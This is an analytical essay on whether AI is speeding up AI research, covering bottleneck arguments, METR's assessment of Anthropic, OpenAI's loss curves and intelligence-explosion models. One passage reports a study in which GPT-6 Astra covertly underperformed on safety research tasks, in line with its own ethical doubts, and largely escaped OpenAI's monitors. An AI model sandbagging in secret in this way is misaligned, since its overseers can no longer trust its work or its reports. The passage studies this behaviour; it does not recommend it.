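Erdil now thinks the main disagreement is over that possibility. In the debate with Daniel Kokotajlo that Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil's main reason was doubt that the software feedback loop would go far with a fixed stock of processors and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil accepts that it could, but thinks there is too little evidence to be highly confident.

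This is a considerable change from 2025. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had founded a company to automate work, expected to wait until 2045 or later. They did not find an intelligence explosion plausible, but they did expect explosive economic growth, with output doubling every year or two. By November 2026, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either probability called for serious planning.

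They differ more sharply about 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game sold on the large online video game shop Steam, and robots that can do simple household jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

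## The case that each field has its own limits

Erdil forecasts that in 2027 AI will be further ahead in video games than in housework. Some people expect such unevenness to last even after AI can do research better than any scientist. They think more intelligence would help every field, but how much would depend on what else the field needs. A mathematician needs little besides thought, whereas a battery laboratory has to charge and discharge a cell many times to learn how long it lasts.

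The best-known version of this view is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He considers what such a system would achieve in its first five to ten years. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in days and the idea that it would have little to add because data is scarce and society is slow to change.

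Amodei proposes treating intelligence as economists treat other inputs, by asking about its "marginal returns", meaning how much a little more of it would help with a given task when other things are scarce. An air force short of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots.

### What else a field needs

Amodei lists five things that could limit what intelligence achieves. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own rate however clever the biologist is, and many experiments cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. Another is data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better without a larger accelerator. A third is that some systems are too complex to predict far ahead. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny measurement errors grow so quickly that vastly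 more computing power extends the forecast only slightly.

People also impose limits, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back several technologies that work, including nuclear power and supersonic flight. The last limit is physical law. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which restricts how densely anyone can pack computation.

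Of these limits, only the laws of physics can never change. Given time, AI could help to build a larger particle accelerator, develop cell tests that replace animal experiments, or improve the way regulators run clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects the other limits to restrict AI heavily at first and less later on. How much AI achieves in a decade depends on how soon those limits ease, which will differ between fields.

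### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in ten

Amodei, who trained in biology, applies this reasoning to that field in the most detail. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

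The argument for that tenfold figure is that these discoveries depend mainly on ingenuity. The same few researchers often make several of them, many began as small projects that nobody thought promising, and some came much later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a researcher who makes one great discovery usually gets a larger laboratory, which helps them make the next. A discovery can also look overdue in hindsight even if nobody at the time could have told it apart from many ideas that led nowhere.

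Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The two rates are similar, but one year is too short for the several rounds of experiments each discovery would need, even though AI could pursue thousands of independent discoveries at once. Clinical trials would add less delay than many people suppose. Amodei attributes much of their length to drugs that barely work, since only a very large study can detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked well, in nine months.

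*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century of progress in a decade, averaged across fields. Amodei's forecast is bolder in one respect, because it is for biology specifically, where experiments are slow and data are often poor.

### How waiting limits the gain from faster thinking

The standard way to calculate the effect of a slow step comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against building computers out of many processors working side by side. About 40 per cent of the instructions in a typical program were housekeeping that had to run in sequence. Even if engineers cut that share to a half or a third of its size, extra processors could make the program only five to seven times as fast. Engineers later turned the argument into a formula known as Amdahl's law:

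speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a battery project takes ten years, three of them spent thinking and seven waiting for experiments, so that *p* is 0.3. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 7.3 years. If AI makes it a thousand times as fast, the project takes seven years and about a day. Speeding up only the thinking can never make the project more than 1.43 times as fast. If a ten-year project in another field needed nine years of thinking and one of waiting, the thousandfold speedup would cut it to just over a year. The same AI system could therefore speed up one field far more than another.

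In June 2026, Anthropic applied this law to society as a whole in *When AI builds itself*. The company expects research skills to carry over to other sciences and thinks capable robots might follow quickly. But it does not expect self-improving AI to change industrial production immediately, and it points out that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution. Anthropic already has this problem on a small scale, as its staff now struggle to review code as fast as AI writes it.

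Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed, but a laboratory can respond by spending more on it. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for this in a model of a research budget. Suppose a third of the budget goes on machines, roughly the share of US research spending that does not go on staff, and the machines become infinitely good at what they do. Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.5. In the model, the laboratory also moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks, which then have 1.5 times as much funding. Research therefore becomes

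1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

If AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need things like microscopes and buildings, the figure falls to 1.44.

The gains are much larger if machines also take over tasks from people. With infinitely capable machines, automating a quarter of the researchers' tasks would make research four times as fast, and automating nine tenths would make it 225 times as fast. Both figures are upper bounds that assume the laboratory's other equipment also improves without limit. The share of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them, which is why Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design but perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

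All these figures depend on how badly a slow task holds up the others. Jones takes the value for a typical field from a study that compared teams of human researchers, so it may not hold for teams of machines. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. This is good evidence about tools that do one task extremely well, but weaker evidence about a system that could do nearly all of an economist's tasks. The same model allows a very large acceleration for such a system.

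### Whether better thinking can remove the waiting

In the calculation for the battery project, AI ran the same experiments as people and only spent less time thinking between them. Suppose the seven years of waiting consist of seven one-year experiments, run one after another, and AI does the thinking ten times as fast. If it also chooses experiments well enough to learn as much from three as people would from seven, the project takes 3.3 years. If simulation then replaces two of those three, the project takes 1.3 years. That is almost eight times as fast as without AI, and more than two thirds of the time saved is time spent waiting for experiments.

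Amodei accepts that AI could help in this way, for instance by learning more from a first round of experiments so that the second can focus on the main questions. The disagreement is about how much this would help. Amodei thinks AI will probably be used to build still better AI, but that this will matter less than people might imagine, because a smarter system would meet the same limits. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. The objection is fair, but there may still be no way round them, or AI may not find one within a few years. Simulations also have to agree with real measurements, so a field with little data may need many slow experiments before it can safely skip any.

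Another reply is that more work can be done during the waiting, even if the wait itself cannot be shortened. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, described tests at Sandia National Laboratories on a computer with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the work in three programs had to run in sequence, so Amdahl's law would have limited the speedup to between about 110 and 200 times. The measured speedups were between 1,016 and 1,021 times. They were higher because the researchers gave the larger machine larger problems, as its users would in practice, and the sequential part did not grow with them.

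A thousand laboratories could run a thousand different seven-year battery projects side by side. No single project would finish sooner, but the field would learn far more in those seven years. This is how Amodei can take seriously 1,000 years of progress in a decade while doubting 100 years of progress in one year. Running projects in parallel works only when they do not depend on one another's results, and somebody has to build and equip the laboratories. It does little for a government that needs one particular weapon or vaccine by next year.

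Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, reduce much of this dispute to how easily intelligence can replace physical work. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people or AI can do remotely, and a physical sector. If each sector needs the other, adding intelligence while physical capacity stays fixed brings smaller and smaller gains until output levels off. If intelligence can readily replace physical work, the gains can continue. Their main scenario assumes that the sectors need each other, but it relies on estimates of how easily factories replace workers with equipment. Those estimates don't measure whether a simulation can replace a year of battery tests, which probably varies by field.

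### What the three views predict

The limits can hold back protection more than attack, so they do not make slow fields safe. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and give it to each person. They think attack and defence could keep pace in cyber operations, where most of the work is digital. Even there, Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found serious software flaws faster than people could fix them.

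Military advantage is relative, so a limit that slows both sides equally may leave it intact. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect that AI by itself will favour peace or democracy, and wants a coalition of democracies to use an early lead in AI to gain military superiority.

People who emphasise wide use agree with much of this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems and would remain even if AI improved itself. They differ from Amodei mainly in expecting the largest effects to take decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both slow adoption and strict speed limits. The argument from slow adoption does not fully cover cyber misuse. The Knight First Amendment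 Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* bases its expectations about jobs on the speed of adoption, but those about misuse on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

The table compares the three views. The strategy entry under "Wide use matters more" extends Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about cautious institutions to armies.

| | Every field soon follows | Wide use matters more | Each field has its own limits | Question in dispute |
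|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI itself | Automated research speeds itself up, perhaps from 2027 | Scarce computing hardware probably stops the feedback loop early | AI keeps improving quickly, with smaller effects elsewhere | How far can software improve on fixed hardware? |
| Other sciences | About a century of progress in a decade, averaged across fields | The large acceleration comes after AI has taken over many ordinary jobs | Very fast in mathematics, slower where experiments or data hold work up | Do research skills carry over, and can thinking replace experiments? |
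| Manufacturing | Robot factories within about two years of automated programming, in the fastest scenario | Output grows as AI spreads through ordinary work | No immediate change, though better robots may come soon | How quickly can people and machines build factories and robots? |
| Cyber operations | Among the first fields to change | Harm depends on the balance between attack and defence | Attack and defence both speed up, but repairs may lag | Do attackers gain more than defenders? |
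| Political and military strategy | Countries come to depend on automated armies | Armies adopt AI at the pace of cautious institutions | A lead could be decisive, but elections and laws keep their own timetable | Does greater intelligence win conflicts, and can a short lead last? |

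## How much of AI research AI already does

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both publishing figures on how much of their own research AI was doing. Some measure code or working time, and others measure how quickly a company's models improve. The speed of improvement is closer to what full automation would change, but its causes are harder to identify.

### Code and working time

In September 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents supplied about three quarters of total workdays. But they did little of the high-level planning, and people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. This figure does not show how many tasks would have failed without help, because some interventions may have cleared up a small misunderstanding while others may have rescued a failing experiment.

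As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The overstatement could be large, since AI tools raised releases far less than lines of code in the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues.

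Staff estimates are no easier to interpret. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In informal Slack polls in October, some staff put the figure as high as 12 times, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier, much smaller Anthropic survey for its framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

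Anthropic's figures on supervision are more informative because they help show whether agents could work without people. Between March and August 2026, the share of work that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be no harder to hand over than the work Claude does now, which is doubtful because a company would normally delegate the easiest tasks first.

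### Two projects that agents ran from start to finish

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running on Claude carried out a whole research project in AI safety. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to do with systems more capable than themselves. The score had a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The researchers measured each method by how much of the gap it closed:

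share of gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a method that scored 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

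The agents spent about 800 hours, while two people working forty-hour weeks would have spent about 80. Still, the agents cost only about $22 an hour, and a company could easily run many more of them. The more serious limits are that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. One possible reason is that agents with a fixed scoring method and hundreds of hours to improve their score will find methods that suit that test.

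The other project gave the AI more freedom but had a less demanding goal. In March 2026, *Nature* published an account of the AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with academic collaborators. The system proposes an idea, searches the literature, writes and runs the code for the experiments, and writes the paper. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones. They scored one of the three highly enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

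That paper reported a legitimate but modest finding, that a training technique had failed to help. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and the team judged that none of its three papers would have met the main conference's standard. People also chose which papers to submit. The AI Scientist therefore showed that a machine can complete every phase of a small project, including choosing the idea, but not that its ideas were worth testing with a frontier company's computing power.

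### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of this establishes that AI models are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside attempt to find out whether they are. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

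The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR included models Anthropic never released, and placed them on the same timeline as the others by using the date when most employees got access. The unreleased models matter because, with public models alone, Mowshowitz says, one could argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and that the pace otherwise didn't change.

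The result depends on how one draws the lines. The last two rows of the table come from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a contributor to the forum LessWrong who used Claude to redraw METR's graph.

| Way of measuring | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
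| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos followed by a faster trend | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same but with the faster trend starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate for all developers is lower, for which it suggests two possible explanations. Earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. If the first explanation is right, part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration comes from underrating its earlier models.

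METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. METR had no decisive evidence for this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but hiring could have contributed. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor.

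Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's scores sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents of the time were too weak, so the later one may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the late 2025 acceleration. If reinforcement learning explains the rest, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along a straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024, whereas the line should get steeper if AI is doing more of the research with each generation.

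Anthropic's internal research data might help to settle how much of AI research AI already does, but most of it is not public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed such information from most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research accelerating further over the next year. This is one of the most important findings, but without the missing material, outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

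There is some reason to trust METR's account, because METR has disclosed unflattering facts about the process, including that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. Anthropic's private view was also close to METR's. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic put the gain in research speed from AI at less than double. In a fuller version, which METR was allowed to read, the company conceded that the gain might be more than double, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa. The evidence that research has accelerated is therefore fairly good, but the size of the acceleration and the share that AI caused are much less certain.

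### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A separate piece of evidence appeared on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text that the company had kept out of training. To calculate the loss, OpenAI takes the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

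loss = average of −log(*p*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively.

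Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the data give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Any speedup in that range would be surprising, because standard scaling laws predict that each further increase in compute will reduce the loss by less than the one before.

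The simplest explanation that doesn't involve AI is that OpenAI had fallen behind. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress came mostly from reasoning models. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare compute to train larger models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in much the same way. gw is not certain this explanation is right, but thinks any alternative has to improve on it.

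A delay could explain part of the sevenfold change. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year. That average includes the long flat stretch and is still more than twice the rate before 2026. The two explanations also lead to different predictions. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of that range, would take between five and six months at the 2026 rate, but more than a year at the four-year average. If the loss is still falling at the 2026 rate late in 2027, a backlog of old ideas will no longer be a plausible explanation.

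The measurements could be misleading. The test data is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, and training models on more code would reduce this loss without necessarily making them better at anything else. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

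*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies use different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable. The comparison gives gw's account some support, because the sharper break is at OpenAI, where loss had stalled. But a backlog at OpenAI would not explain a faster fall at Anthropic.

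Loss also leaves out everything that models learn from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index showed a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. In a note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while the loss stays flat, and that the balance between the two has shifted over time. Until somebody tests this hypothesis, the sevenfold figure is good evidence of faster pretraining progress at one company, but poor evidence that its models are becoming more capable seven times as fast.

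### Judgement and reliability

Anthropic says that people still have a large lead in choosing goals. To measure the gap, it found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had gone wrong, these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is more meaningful, provided that Claude judges its own proposals fairly.

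For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

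The same test found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR's main estimate relies on a version of that index, so scores growing twice as fast may not mean that useful research ability is growing twice as fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR have a similar worry about their own tests, and warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. However, Epoch AI's work differs from training a frontier model, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

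An agent may also do a task worse than it can. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the instructions described the work as capabilities research and about 10 per cent when they described it as safety research. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the gap, which was essentially absent in an earlier model.

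This complicates OpenAI's expectation that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. It also weakens any measure of automation based on agents' hours, because an hour of deliberately poor work counts the same as an hour of good work. A company that cannot detect such work has to keep people checking the results, even if its agents have all the skills they need.

### Which definitions of full automation remain unmet

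OpenAI says it has reached its target of a research intern, and no company claims to have reached any of the other main targets. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would do much more of the planning, which its agents seldom do now. A system that builds its own successor is further away. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

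METR's numbers also allow a rough check against Cotra's thresholds. If Anthropic's pace is 2.0 times what it was, and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, then removing its AIs would cut the pace to about 1.2, a loss of 40 per cent. The true loss would be somewhat larger, because AI was already helping before October 2025. Parity would require that Anthropic lose less by removing its people than by removing its AIs, so its agents alone would have to keep up more than about half of the present pace. To meet Cotra's test for full automation, they would have to keep up more than three quarters of it. Neither is plausible, because the agents cannot yet do the most important parts of training by themselves.

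Adequacy is harder to rule out, because it requires only that agents make some progress when left alone. None of these measurements tested that, since people chose the problem in Anthropic's supervision experiment and picked the papers that the AI Scientist submitted. A company's research can also speed up a great deal without meeting any of Cotra's thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

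## Whether automated research would keep speeding itself up

AI can speed up AI research without causing it to keep accelerating. If a company's agents doubled its research pace and then had no further effect, its models would improve twice as fast, but at a steady rate. For the pace to keep rising on the same stock of processors, each improvement in the agents must help produce the next one sooner. Better agents raise the pace as a larger research staff would, but new ideas also become harder to find, which slows it.

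### A workforce that grows with its own results

Chan and colleagues describe this contest with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

*dA*/*dt* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of AI software. If this year's methods match last year's performance with a third of the compute, *A* has tripled. The left-hand side, *dA*/*dt*, is how fast *A* is rising, and *E* is the amount of research labour, human or AI.

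The exponent *λ* (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when researchers are added. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0, the same staff can keep *A* growing at a constant percentage rate indefinitely. If it is 1, their percentage growth rate halves every time *A* doubles.

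With a human staff, *E* depends on hiring. Once AI does all the research, *E* depends on *A* itself. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same processors. If the improvement is in training instead, the company gets cleverer researchers rather than more of them, and Chan and colleagues assume, with some doubt, that these count for proportionally more. Either way, *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

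(1/*A*) × *dA*/*dt* = *c* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

Here *c* is another constant. The growth rate rises as *A* rises only if *λ* is greater than *β*. The ratio *λ*/*β* is called the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a constant percentage rate if *r* is 1, and gradually slows if *r* is below 1.

For a worked example, Chan and colleagues set *λ* at 1.40 and *β* at 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39 and *λ* − *β* is 0.39. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. They allow 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is roughly the recent pace for training software. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take

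4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The 17-month figure is much less certain than it looks. With *λ* at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6, as if they never got in one another's way. Halving both exponents would leave *r* unchanged but stretch the tenfold rise to about 32 months. On the other hand, the example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when millions of automated researchers replace a few thousand people. That jump could be large even if *r* were below 1 and the pace declined afterwards.

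### Where the estimates of *r* come from

The exponents come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers in each field and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models had the highest, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields ran from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so the data for those fields are consistent with feedback that fades.

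The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind them. Leaving out fields can bias *r* in either direction, depending on whether effort in them grew faster or slower than in the fields counted. The estimates of software progress also mostly leave out what companies do to a model after pretraining, and including it could raise *r*.

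A more serious problem is that compute was growing rapidly throughout the period. Some inventions, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only in large training runs. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore also have required more processors. If so, *r* would be lower once the stock of processors stopped growing.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that includes compute, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year (a tripling), compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Compute took about two thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two thirds of the weight:

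*r* ≈ 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Even this figure is too high if the processors available for experiments stay fixed, because automated researchers can then increase only the labour that goes into research. Under a common assumption about how labour and processors combine, the returns would fall to a third of their original value, which is labour's share. That reduces the estimates based on papers to between about 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low for research to accelerate.

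### Whether thought can replace experiments

How large that correction should be depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra thought can make up for scarce compute, and *r* above 1 is enough for an explosion. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort, however many automated researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

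Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two up to 2024. One version of their model gave 2.58, which would mean that compute and staff can easily replace each other. A second version gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that more thinking is almost useless without more experiments.

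The versions differ in what they count as an experiment. One uses raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought far more of it per employee, so it appears to replace staff. Another assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest current training run. Those runs grew so fast that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, but the companies kept paying for experiments, as they would if researchers could not work without them.

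Neither result deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both results could be wrong.

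There may be ways around a shortage of compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same processors could run more of them. This helps only if experiments of a fixed size remain informative. If experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, which benefit from the same algorithms, a company can run only as many as before. More promisingly, AI might get steadily better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, but nobody knows how far that skill could improve.

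A compute ceiling would still leave room for a very large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a version of the bottleneck argument in which the elasticity is about 0.83. In that case, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress at the old pace would take 12 days. The pace could not rise any further, but at first the effects on other fields would be almost the same as if it could.

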